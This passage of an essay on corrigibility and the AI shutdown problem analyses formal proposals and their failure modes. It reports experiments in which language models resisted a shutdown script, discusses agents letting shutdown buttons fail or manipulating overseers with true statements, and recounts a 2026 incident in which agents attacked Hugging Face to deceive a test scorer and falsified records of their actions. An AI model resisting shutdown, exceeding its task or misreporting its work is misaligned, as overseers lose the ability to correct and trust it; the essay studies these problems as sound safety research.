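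But the agent has no incentive to keep the button working either. Suppose the button is about to fail and repairing it would reduce the agent's utility by 1. If the agent repairs the button, it gets 99 whether or not someone presses it, but if it lets the button fail, it keeps running and gets 100. It therefore lets the button fail, which violates the requirement to repair safety measures. This failure is central because Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an agent that wants to preserve its switch even when it could modify itself.

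The condition on building other agents fails for the same reason. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose making the machinery obey shutdown commands lowers utility by 1, and U_S falls to −1,000 if someone presses the button and the machinery keeps going.

| Machinery | U_N with no press | U_S after a press | Compensation | Total after a press |
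|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys shutdown | 99 | 1 | 98 | 99 |
| Ignores shutdown | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent builds the machinery that ignores shutdown, because the formula compensates it for the damage. This remains true however large the damage is.

Indifference can also lead the agent to press its own button. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. When the button is pressed, the formula gives the agent the utility it would expect if the button were not pressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. An agent that could not reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button. Soares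 and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this, but they think the failure to maintain shutdown will be harder to fix.

They trace it to a conflict between two of their own conditions. A pure U_N maximizer would spend no resources on keeping the button working, so an agent that behaves exactly like one until someone presses the button can't spend any either. Read this way, the conditions are inconsistent. But "otherwise maximize U_N" could also mean that the agent should pursue U_N after spending what is needed to maintain its shutdown behavior. That removes the contradiction but doesn't specify how much the agent should spend on maintenance. Some limit is needed, because without one the agent might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

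*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) gives some reason to prefer the more generous reading. Holtman constructs a safety layer for utility-maximizing agents and proves that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", where nothing is strong enough to break it. His agents have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer.

"Shut down" needs a definition too. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby. If the agent has to take the building apart first, part of the agent must keep running for days.

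### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for less than full corrigibility. His agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. His proofs cover more agents than the proofs of Soares and colleagues, because he does not assume that the agent maximizes expected utility.

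The agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. At first, these actions affect only the probability of a press. Thornley's First Theorem states that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers to shut down will reliably try to cause one.

| Condition | What it requires | What happens without it |
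|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available | Utility indifference drops this condition, with the problems above |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account | The agent cannot think even one step ahead |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent does not care whether it tried to manipulate the button, if everything else is the same | The agent could dislike manipulating the button for its own sake |
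| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to the agent | It is hard to see how this would help |
| Transitivity | An agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z | It is hard to see how this would help |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers | The agent can hardly act sensibly under uncertainty |

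The proof depends on Better Chances. Preventing a press moves probability from shutting down to running, so an agent that prefers running must prefer to prevent the press.

An agent with no preference about shutdown would escape this result, but the Second Theorem shows that such agents are hard to make. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts and shuts down either early or late. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the shutdown time is the same. If it is indifferent between 3 facts with an early shutdown and 2 facts with a late one, it must prefer 4 facts with an early shutdown to 2 with a late one. By the same reasoning, each early outcome can tie with at most one late outcome, so the agent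 has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairings of an early outcome with a late one.

The agent might still leave the button alone if interfering meant giving up enough of what it wants. The Third Theorem limits how far we can rely on this. It keeps Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and also assumes that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when it shuts down. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose also that it considers shutting down after the first step no better or worse than discovering nothing at the second step and then shutting down. Then the agent would give up 50 facts at the first step to stay running and discover 101 at the second. A more patient agent would give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

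The theorems show that an agent that meets all their conditions will often break Thornley's three requirements, so a safe agent has to violate at least one condition. They do not prove that the requirements contradict each other. Thornley checked the conditions one by one and found none that a useful agent could clearly violate while staying safe, but he has not proved this impossible for any of them.

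### What changes when someone asks

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that Thornley's agent decides what to do about the button before anyone has asked it to stop. For comparison, a dog may want to eat something disgusting from the pavement but also want to drop it if his owner asks. Thorstad adds a step at which a person can ask the agent to shut down.

A request can change what the agent expects to happen. Suppose it thinks its plan has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −1,000 and will otherwise earn 100. Carrying on is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, compared with 1 for shutting down. If someone asks the agent to stop and it raises its estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 20%, carrying on is worth −120, so it prefers to shut down. An agent that respects people's wishes may also dislike disabling the button after a request, which would violate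 Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

This works only if the agent's measure of a catastrophe is roughly right. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent that has to maximize people's internal satisfaction but is not sure what that involves. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. It would know from their protests that they object, but its measure doesn't count objections.

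Thorstad replies that it is a big step from an agent that doesn't always do what people want to one that ignores an urgent warning of catastrophe. He is right that the theorems don't establish that an agent would ignore such a warning. This is a serious gap in the argument as a forecast about AI systems, but it matters less for worst-case alignment, where the breaker only needs a plausible model with the wrong measure.

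The experimental evidence is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions also asked the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instructions said that shutdown had priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models completely stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to shut down.

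These models are from 2025, and nothing serious was at stake in the task. The results suggest that most of them were trying to finish their assigned work, and that a clear request usually outweighed that aim. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* drew a similar lesson from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Arbital had predicted that an AI system would by default look for ways to avoid shutdown once it understood that shutdown would end its actions. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to understand this, but the commenter doubted that anyone expected it to hack into Anthropic to avoid retirement.

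### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's own solution is to drop Completeness. Ruth had no preference between the painting and the piano, and an extra $10 did not give her one. Similarly, he proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, which he calls POST-agency. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 if shutdown came at the same time in both histories, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs with different shutdown times.

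A gap alone does not protect the button, since an agent with no preference might either disable it or leave it alone. In "Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency" (2025), Thornley argues that under some further conditions the agent will ignore how likely each length is and consider only how well it does within each length. In the earlier example, the agent leaves the button alone because disabling it would leave the agent with 98 instead of 100 if it kept running.

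By the same rule, though, the agent would not give up 1 unit to make an unreliable button more reliable, because it would have 1 unit less whether its run was long or short. Utility indifference left the same gap. Thornley does not claim to fill it, and he notes that corrigibility also includes repairing the button and keeping new agents correctable.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal by training agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where an agent could lengthen the game by moving onto a button. The training reward encouraged agents to vary the length of their games. They scored each agent on neutrality, which for two possible lengths is

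−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p),

where p is the chance of a long game. They also scored usefulness, the share of the available coins that the agent collects for the length it ends up with. According to Thorstad, the trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both.

He objects that these scores obscure a drawback. Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one, and always collects the maximum.

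| Chance of a long game | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 1 | 90.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 50.5 |

The perfectly neutral agent gives up nearly half the coins. As the long game offered more coins, the number lost would grow without limit, but with only two possible game lengths, the share lost would stay below half. Cullen and colleagues accept that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

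How much this matters depends on why the agent would want a longer run. In the grid world, the agent can get extra coins by delaying shutdown, but it is supposed to leave the button alone and forgo them. The loss is harder to accept when people want the agent to keep operating. A delivery robot that did not care how long it lasted might take a faster route despite a high risk of being wrecked.

### A disposition without a definition

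The shutdown button was a simplified stand-in for something broader. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes Yudkowsky's idea of an agent that thinks about itself as its programmers do. They know that its design may contain errors and that it would be dangerous for it to take drastic or unusual actions without asking. The agent should likewise see itself as incomplete, with people outside it trying to complete it. If it calculates that a strange action would be enormously valuable, it should suspect that the calculation is wrong.

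This attitude would cover repairs, successors and honest reports without a separate rule for each, but it is only described in words. Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they were not even close to formalizing an agent that understood it might be flawed. Adding uncertainty about the goal isn't enough, as the example of the agent with the opiates shows.

Christiano has suggested that corrigibility might have a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a system that is corrigible enough would help people find its remaining faults and so become more corrigible over time. For example, if a system reported 90% of its faults and its developers fixed those, 100 faults would fall to 10 after one round and to 1 after two. But if one of the faults was a tendency to hide faults of a certain type, more rounds would not remove it.

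Christiano's *AI alignment topics* lists as open questions what this basin would mean formally and whether it exists. A formal definition would have to specify how far a given system is from being corrigible, how that distance changes as people correct the system, and which outcomes are acceptable.

Researchers disagree about some of what the list should contain. Soares and colleagues and Thornley both require the agent not to cause its own shutdown. Thorstad drops this requirement, because a system about to cause a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go further and propose giving an AI system the goal of shutting down, so that it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone if it escaped human control. Soares and colleagues pointed out that a system without access to its own shutdown button could try to manipulate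 people into pressing it, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this danger is not so serious.

### What counts as manipulating an overseer?

In some cases a system is clearly deceiving its overseer, such as when it tells her the shutdown button works after it has cut the wire, or when it deletes the record of its own mistakes.

Suppose she asks whether she should shut the system down, and it answers truthfully that a shutdown would delay a hospital's test results by a day. She would want to know that. But the system might have chosen this fact from many true ones because it was the most likely to stop her from shutting it down.

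Defining manipulation as causing false beliefs would permit the careful selection of true ones. If we instead called influence manipulative when Ruth would object once she knew how it worked, we would miss the case of the man whom an advertisement led to a life of making paperclips, since he looked back over the process and found nothing wrong. Nor can we simply forbid the system to choose its words for their effect on Ruth's decision, because she asked her question so that the answer would affect it. To separate informing her from steering her, we would need to know what she ought to decide after a fair presentation of the facts, but people like her can reach different decisions depending on which argument comes first.

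Soares and colleagues ran into the same problem in their model. They represented a manipulative action as one that requires the agent to give something up and makes the shutdown button less likely to be pressed. But an agent might also put extra effort into making sure that a new subsystem is corrigible, which could reassure the programmers. That action fits the same description, even though it isn't manipulative.

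In ELK, researchers can often leave borderline cases open. Doing so is riskier with corrigibility, because an agent that gains from manipulation will search for whatever the definition leaves out. Soares and colleagues therefore reject penalties for deception as a general solution. They compare them to adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil in a toaster design that burns bread.

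Training the agent to dislike manipulation is difficult for a related reason. Thornley points out that an agent that has learned not to block the button could still make threats, build a decoy button or get another agent to interfere. Developers could train against each of these, but they couldn't tell whether the agent had learned the general concept or only a list of forbidden tricks.

### Ranked objectives

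In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) claims to have made corrigibility implementable. He first shows that no single reward function can meet all five conditions from 2015 in every environment that has an off switch after which the agent earns 0, a way to tamper with the reward, and catastrophes that the reward wrongly scores as good. He therefore gives the agent five separate objectives.

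| Rank | Objective | How the agent scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| 2 | Access to the switch | 0 if the expected chance that the switch works stays the same, less if it changes |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | 0 if the prospects for a range of other goals stay the same, less if they change |
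| 5 | The task | Between −B and B |

The agent maximizes a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that safety always takes priority. Suppose B is 100 and the weights are 1,000, 700, 600, 500 and 1. Acting without approval lowers the agent's score by 2,000 points. The most it could gain from truthfulness, low impact and the task together is 1,200 + 500 + 200 = 1,900, so it waits for approval. Nayebi proves that in a game with one decision, the best policy always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects.

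The 2025 paper *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences. As its title suggests, it calls for both Thornley's preference gaps and goals that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh. Nayebi's weights are meant to give goals that kind of priority.

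Nayebi's definitions are exact but narrower than the terms they define. The objective for access to the switch penalizes both increases and decreases in access, so the agent would lose points for repairing a broken switch, even though the 2015 requirement is that it should repair one.

Another gap is that the proof rules out lying to the overseer but not manipulating her with true statements. Once the agent is waiting, it still earns more on the task if she approves. In the earlier example, it gets 100 if she lets it run and 1 if she switches it off. If a well-chosen true statement lowers the chance of shutdown from 10% to 5%, the agent's expected task reward rises from 90.1 to 95.05. The agent will make that statement unless the measure of impact happens to penalize it.

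For longer games, Nayebi requires every agent the system creates to inherit the same five objectives, which meets the condition on successors by design. He also allows for small errors in the learned objectives and bounds the chance that the system acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible.

The assumptions behind that limit are very restrictive. Each safety objective has a margin, the number of points by which obeying it beats breaking it. Every margin has to exceed

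2 · B_max · γ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each round of delay, and B_max is the sum of the four safety weights plus B times the task weight. The margin for low impact is at most its own weight, which is less than a quarter of B_max because the other three safety weights are larger. The assumption can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. A reward one round away would have to count for less than a ninth of the same reward now. As in Thornley's Third Theorem, safety comes at the expense of patience, and an agent this impatient would be of little use for long tasks.

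Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are independent. An agent can defer perfectly to an overseer who makes bad decisions, or do good while ignoring its overseer. To guarantee a benefit even in the one-decision game, he has to assume that the person switches the agent off whenever she expects it to do more harm than good.

### Checking an agent that someone has modified

An attacker might overwrite the five objectives, so Nayebi asks whether a verifier could check an arbitrary agent afterwards. No program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem.

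He claims that checking becomes feasible if the verifier considers only a limited number of steps. A randomized program could then decide in polynomial time whether the chance of a violation is exactly zero, without revealing the model's weights or its users' data. If the agent and its environment are both deterministic, the verifier can run them for that many steps.

The claim seems too strong when the environment behaves randomly. Suppose the environment randomly assigns true or false to the variables of a logical formula, and the agent misbehaves only if the formula is true. The chance of misbehavior is zero exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. A verifier that could always detect this would solve Boolean satisfiability, which Cook and Levin showed to be NP-hard, and few specialists expect a fast randomized method for that.

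Repeated testing supports a weaker guarantee. If an agent misbehaves in at least 1% of runs, the chance that the misbehavior appears in none of 500 independent runs is under 1%. Testing will probably not find a violation that happens once in a trillion runs, or one that an attacker has timed to occur after the test ends.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Utility indifference, POST-agency and Nayebi's ranking all give the agent a task of its own and then try to stop the task from interfering with shutdown. In 2024 Max Harms proposed giving the agent no task of its own. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with him, Harms thinks a goal such as curing cancer creates drives that work against corrigibility, so developers should train an agent whose only goal is to be corrigible. It would work on curing cancer because the people in charge had asked it to, and it would tell them about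 anything that might be going wrong.

This removes the conflict that Soares and colleagues found, because the agent no longer has a separate U_N to maximize. It has no reason of its own to keep running when people want it to stop. It also has a reason to spend 1 to repair the button, since a working button serves its only goal.

But the proposal depends more on the definition than the others do. An agent that maximized its overseer's ability to correct it might refuse to let her retire, or keep interrupting her to ask for corrections. Harms has tried to write a formula based on how much power the overseer has, which he called "Formal (Faux) Corrigibility".

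Training is also unlikely to produce exactly the intended goal. The proposal can still work if the goal is close enough that the agent helps people find the error, as it would if Christiano is right about the basin of attraction. If the agent instead protects its slightly wrong idea of corrigibility, people will still face the original problem.

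## Can a problem be solved while its target stays partly undefined?

Nobody has an exact definition of a model's knowledge, a person's true values or corrigibility, but people agree about many cases of each. When critics say that a problem involving one of these concepts is ill-posed, researchers often reply that the agreed cases are enough. On this view, a method solves the problem if it gets every clear case right, even if it doesn't get the borderline ones right. Whether this works depends on what makes a case clear and on what a system does in unclear cases.

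### Verdicts that hold under every sharpening

A vague word leaves some questions open, and there are usually several ways to make it precise enough to settle them. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true under every admissible way of making it completely precise, and false if it is false under all of them. If these sharpenings disagree, the sentence is neither true nor false. Philosophers call this approach supervaluation. An admissible sharpening has to keep the answers that the word already gives, so no admissible sharpening of "safe" can apply to a murder victim.

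The table applies three sharpenings of "the human is safe" to a woman who lives alone.

| Outcome | Body: she is alive and uninjured | Mind: someone with her memories and character exists | Freedom: she is alive, uninjured and free to leave | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to work and comes home as usual | Yes | Yes | Yes | Settled: safe |
| An intruder kills her and an actor takes her place | No | No | No | Settled: not safe |
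| A machine keeps her healthy in a locked house | Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| Her body dies, but a close computer copy of her mind keeps running | No | Yes | No | Open |

Let A(x) be a method's answer in case x, and s(x) the answer under sharpening s. The method gets every clear case right if

A(x) = s(x) for every s, whenever all the sharpenings agree about x.

Christiano's universality had the same form, since it required a system to be well informed on every reasonable account of a computation's beliefs.

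The answer to one borderline question can still limit the acceptable answers to another. Fine's example is a blob of color on the border between pink and red. We could sharpen the words so that the blob counts as pink, or so that it counts as red, but "the blob is pink and red" is false under every sharpening. Now suppose a reporter answers that the woman in the locked house is not safe but that the computer copy is. Each answer is acceptable alone, but no column of the table contains both. A stricter standard would therefore require a single sharpening that fits all of the method's answers.

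Someone who cares about memories and freedom but not about bodies would accept both answers. If we admit her sharpening, the pair becomes acceptable. How much is settled depends on which sharpenings we admit, as with Ruth's ways of reflecting.

### Why clear cases might be enough

Christiano and colleagues argue that a reporter that answers only unambiguous questions may be enough to make powerful AI safe. They compare a good future to the diamond in the SmartVault. People need an AI system to keep them alive and well while they become wiser. They can then answer the hard questions themselves, such as what the best possible civilization would look like, so the system doesn't have to.

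When a system is keeping a woman safe, checking on her involves no borderline cases. If she comes home from work as usual, she is safe under any precise definition of "safe". If it has become unclear whether she is alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, and the system should have avoided that outcome whatever the answer is. It therefore never has to decide whether a computer copy of her would really be her.

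To notice that something has gone wrong, people would ask why things look normal, as with the replaced chair. A camera might show a healthy woman because she is healthy, or because someone has built a lifelike automaton. The automaton could have been made to do almost anything, so it will act as she normally does only if someone worked hard to make it do so.

Christiano and colleagues apply the same idea to a system that has to put a strawberry on a plate. If the system assembles the object from scratch, people may disagree about whether it counts as a strawberry, but they can still ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the system did anything unusual. Nobody disputes that this earlier plant was a strawberry plant. Christiano and colleagues hope to check in a similar way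 that people's thinking has developed normally.

The claim that ambiguity means trouble is more convincing over a day than over a century. Over a century, people might gradually replace parts of their brains with machines and be glad they did. Ordinary medicine also produces unclear cases, such as a patient in a coma. Something has gone wrong for her, but a system that only avoided unclear outcomes would have no guidance on how to treat her.

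### Leaving the hard questions to later selves

The 2021 proposal covers long periods by dividing them into short ones. Suppose Ruth's AI system is deciding whether to lock her front door tonight.

1. The system predicts Ruth's next 24 hours under each action. She questions the reporter about the possible Ruths of tomorrow and chooses the one she would most like to take over from her. If one has eaten and the other has missed a meal, she will probably pick the one who has eaten.
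2. Tomorrow's Ruth chooses the next delegate in the same way. She doesn't exist yet, so the system has to predict her choice.
3. This repeats many times. Each delegate normally picks a slightly later version of herself, but she can pick someone else, for instance if she is about to die or thinks another person would choose more wisely.
4. The last delegate has learned enough to have opinions about the far future. The system predicts how much she would like the results of each action it could take tonight, and takes the one she would like best.

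The system doesn't have to predict those opinions in detail. Whatever the last delegate thinks, she will probably be unhappy if people have lost control of their future. The system can therefore keep people safe, gain influence on their behalf and wait for instructions. Christiano and colleagues expect this to be feasible because an AI system seeking power for itself would also have to plan for resources its later copies would use.

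They list four assumptions:

- It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy, even while the system carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep its options open.
- People accept a future in which AI systems provide the basics, by present moral standards, and mostly wait for them to work out the rest.
- The system can reason about what people want, and what future people will say, at least as well as the report on ELK does.
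- The people involved are reasonable and can follow reasoning of that kind too.

A perfect reporter would not make any of these true. If rival systems are competing for resources, for example, keeping people safe may take a lot of them. Christiano and colleagues use the chain to illustrate why narrow questions might be enough, and say that the chain isn't fully precise or necessarily desirable. They also note that the real world is uncertain, so each delegate would have to choose between probability distributions over successors.

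Winer's 2026 account of the Alignment Research Center's work describes a more modest goal in a section called "Aligned to What?" The AI system keeps its user safe and helps her learn about the world, guided by her current preferences, and leaves the questions she can't yet answer to her future self. Winer calls deferring to this future self corrigibility and distinguishes it from deferring to the model's guess about an idealized future self. The 2021 chain relies heavily on such guesses because the system has to act now on the predicted opinions of someone far in the future.

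Waiting for the real Ruth avoids some of this guesswork, but the system will have shaped the world she lives in, and it could earn her approval by making her easy to please. Christiano and colleagues propose that a possible future should be judged by someone who doesn't live in it. For example, a Ruth whose door was locked could judge the future in which it wasn't. They acknowledge the complication that she might want different things from anyone living there. Winer also wants to separate the judgment from the system's influence.

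### How a chain of good choices can go wrong

If each delegate serves for one day, a century requires about 36,500 of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses the same number of days in a version of the sorites paradox. A one-day-old human is a child, and one more day never seems to turn a child into an adult, so a person aged 36,500 days must be a child, which is absurd. Similarly, each Ruth might have good reason to trust the next, even though the first would never have trusted the last.

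Suppose each choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing an error that nobody notices. The chance of a century, or 36,500 choices, without such an error is 0.9999^36,500, or about 2.6%. This estimate is too pessimistic if later delegates correct some of the errors, and too optimistic if mistakes make further mistakes more likely.

Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors could accumulate, but reply that people already live with this risk. Ruth's actions today affect who she will be tomorrow, with or without an AI system. The comparison is only partly fair, because in ordinary life a later Ruth whose values have drifted can't influence what happens tonight, whereas in the chain the system acts tonight on its prediction of what that later Ruth will want.

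Someone could also cause the drift deliberately, for example with an advertisement that makes a man devote his life to making paperclips. Christiano and colleagues would consider all the advertisements he could have watched, rather than ask the reporter to detect the manipulation. If he has no preference between 1,000 of them beforehand, and only one would make him love paperclips, then on average his possible later selves think a world full of paperclips is bad. The system can then discount the unusual verdict without knowing how the advertisement works.

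Averaging can fail too, as in their own example. Suppose most changes to the atmosphere would slowly drive people mad without obvious symptoms. Sanity would then be unusual across the atmospheres a system might consider, so averaging would favor madness. They suggest giving more weight to conditions similar to the ones people have adapted to. That is sensible, but somebody has to decide which similarities matter, and the advertisement was harmful in a world that otherwise looked normal.

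### What a strong optimizer does with a gap

A powerful system may also search for borderline cases because they score well. Suppose a care company tells an AI system to look after the woman described in the table as cheaply as possible.

| Outcome | Sharpenings under which she is safe | Daily saving | Saving × share of sharpenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 3 of 3 | $10 | $10 |
| Locked house | 2 of 3 | $40 | $27 |
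| Computer copy | 1 of 3 | $90 | $30 |
| Murder and an actor | 0 of 3 | $95 | $0 |

The system replaces her with the copy if it rejects only clearly unsafe outcomes, or if it multiplies each saving by the share of sharpenings under which she is safe. Only a rule that requires outcomes to be clearly safe leaves her ordinary life alone.

Even this rule needs more than correct answers in the clear cases. The copy isn't a clear case, so a reporter could get every clear case right and still answer "yes, she is safe" about the copy. A system that trusted the reporter would then choose the copy. The reporter therefore also has to recognize when a case isn't clear.

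Christiano and colleagues partly answer this with questions about history. "Is she safe?" may have no definite answer for the copy, but "Is she living as she did last week, with nothing unusual done to her?" has one. This works when people know which ordinary course of events to ask about. It protects less against changes they have no concepts for, which a system that searches widely may also find.

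Researchers have long found it hard to write such protection into a goal. Taylor and colleagues (2016) considered asking for a cure for Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic". They reported that simple attempts to formalize goals like this usually produce functions that reward unintended behavior. *Alignment can improve generalisation* connects the difficulty to concepts that "splinter" in unfamiliar situations, where features that used to occur together no longer do. In ordinary life, a woman's body, memories and freedom usually stay together, so whether she is safe does not depend on which of them we mean.

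The border around the clear cases is vague too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is twilight, which lies between day and night but has no sharp beginning itself. Fine allows that "admissible" may be vague, although some philosophers regard this higher-order vagueness as an illusion. Other examples are easy to construct. Locking the woman's door for one minute leaves her clearly safe and locking it for a year doesn't, but nobody can name the minute at which the case becomes borderline.

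A vague boundary is manageable when we can stay well away from it. A system that never locked anyone in for more than a minute would not need to know exactly how long is too long. But that margin may be hard to keep if the system gains something from each extra minute and can argue that one more makes no difference.

### Ambiguity as an excuse

A standard that ignores borderline cases also gives developers a reason to classify their failures as borderline. The company could defend the locked house by saying that "safe" was ambiguous. Christiano gave a similar warning about "knowledge".

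Some questions look indeterminate only because people lack a way to answer them. Detectives once couldn't solve some murder cases because the suspect had an identical twin. Some of those cases became solvable when detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. Similarly, a snake's tail begins where its ribs end, though "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds like a question without an answer. According to the encyclopedia, people who wrongly call a question indeterminate may stop investigating too soon.

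To make "borderline" harder to use as an excuse, anyone who calls a case borderline should have to state two admissible sharpenings that give opposite answers, preferably from a list agreed on before the test. We can also look for a nearby claim that is definite. It may be unclear whether the woman in the locked house is safe, but she cannot leave, and a system that reported that she could would have failed. These precautions still require judgment, because people can disagree about what belongs on the list.

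### Staying away from ambiguous situations

Stuart Armstrong suggested a more direct response in *Models of preferences in distant situations*. If it is unclear what people's preferences imply in a situation, that may be a reason to avoid the situation entirely. His example is a future in which computer copies replace people but lose a good deal in the copying. Armstrong thinks it might be better to notice that human flourishing may have ended in that future, and avoid it, than to argue about whether human preferences apply to the copies.

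He reached this proposal through a simpler case. Someone believes he would save his money if he were poor, but he would actually spend it. His present opinion is wrong about what he would want. He doesn't have the preference he would have if he were poor, and he may never have it. That preference could also depend on whether he became poor through medical bills, alcoholism or a bad investment. An AI system that could choose how he became poor would therefore be choosing the preferences it later served.

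The proposal concerns moral ambiguity, not novelty. Armstrong sees no problem with spaceships, or even computer copies, in a world where today's morality still applies easily. He would be more cautious about a world with voluntary slaves, even if everything else in it were familiar.

Avoiding ambiguous futures deprives people of whatever good those futures contain. In the care example, they lose only money. But suppose a woman with severe dementia could have an implant that would restore her abilities and change her character, and it is unclear whether the person who wakes up will be her. Refusing the implant avoids that question but leaves her to decline. The rule would need exceptions for cases where the alternatives are clearly bad, and those exceptions require comparing a clear harm with an unclear benefit.

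The rule could also preserve a society's current confusion. A system that had followed it in 1700 might have prevented changes that seemed morally bewildering then but that most people welcome now. Keeping the whole world out of an ambiguous situation may also restrict the freedom of people who want to enter it.

Plaut's research agenda takes a related but less absolute approach, in which a system should detect when a situation is unfamiliar or uncertain, then ask for help or fall back on a safe action. Asking works well if the overseer knows something the system doesn't. In a truly borderline case, there is no fact for her to know, so her answer decides how to make the word more precise. That may be acceptable when she is deciding about her own life.

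Armstrong has also worked on extending concepts to new situations instead of avoiding them, as he explained in a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. One example is "mass" after physicists learned about special relativity. They could keep the word for an object's mass at rest, m, or use it for a quantity that grows with speed v,

m / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. For a car on a motorway, the two differ by about 5 parts in a million billion. At 60% of the speed of light, they differ by 25%. Everyday uses of "mass" could not have shown which extension was right, and physicists mostly chose the rest mass because it was more convenient. People could make a similar choice about "safe", but they are less likely to agree on what the word should be convenient for.

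### A clear failure in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, some of which turned out to be impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it. They took part even though they recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

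Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions, so the verdict rests partly on the agents' own reasoning. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, some agents asked whether the plan was within scope, and one suggested they needed permission. It is hard to think of an admissible sharpening of "solve these test problems" that includes breaking into another company. OpenAI also called the behavior unintended.

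A method that handled only clear cases would have been valuable here. The agents already had a way to generate the answers, but they attacked because they believed, apparently wrongly, that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. So they worked on falsifying the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. People who ask how an outcome came about therefore need evidence that the system can't rewrite, or a reporter that honestly reveals what it knows.

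People are more likely to notice and report clear failures, so the incident does not show that these are the only danger. Another company can complain if its systems are broken into, but if a system gradually made its users easier to please, perhaps no one would think anything was wrong. OpenAI took about a week to discover even the attack.
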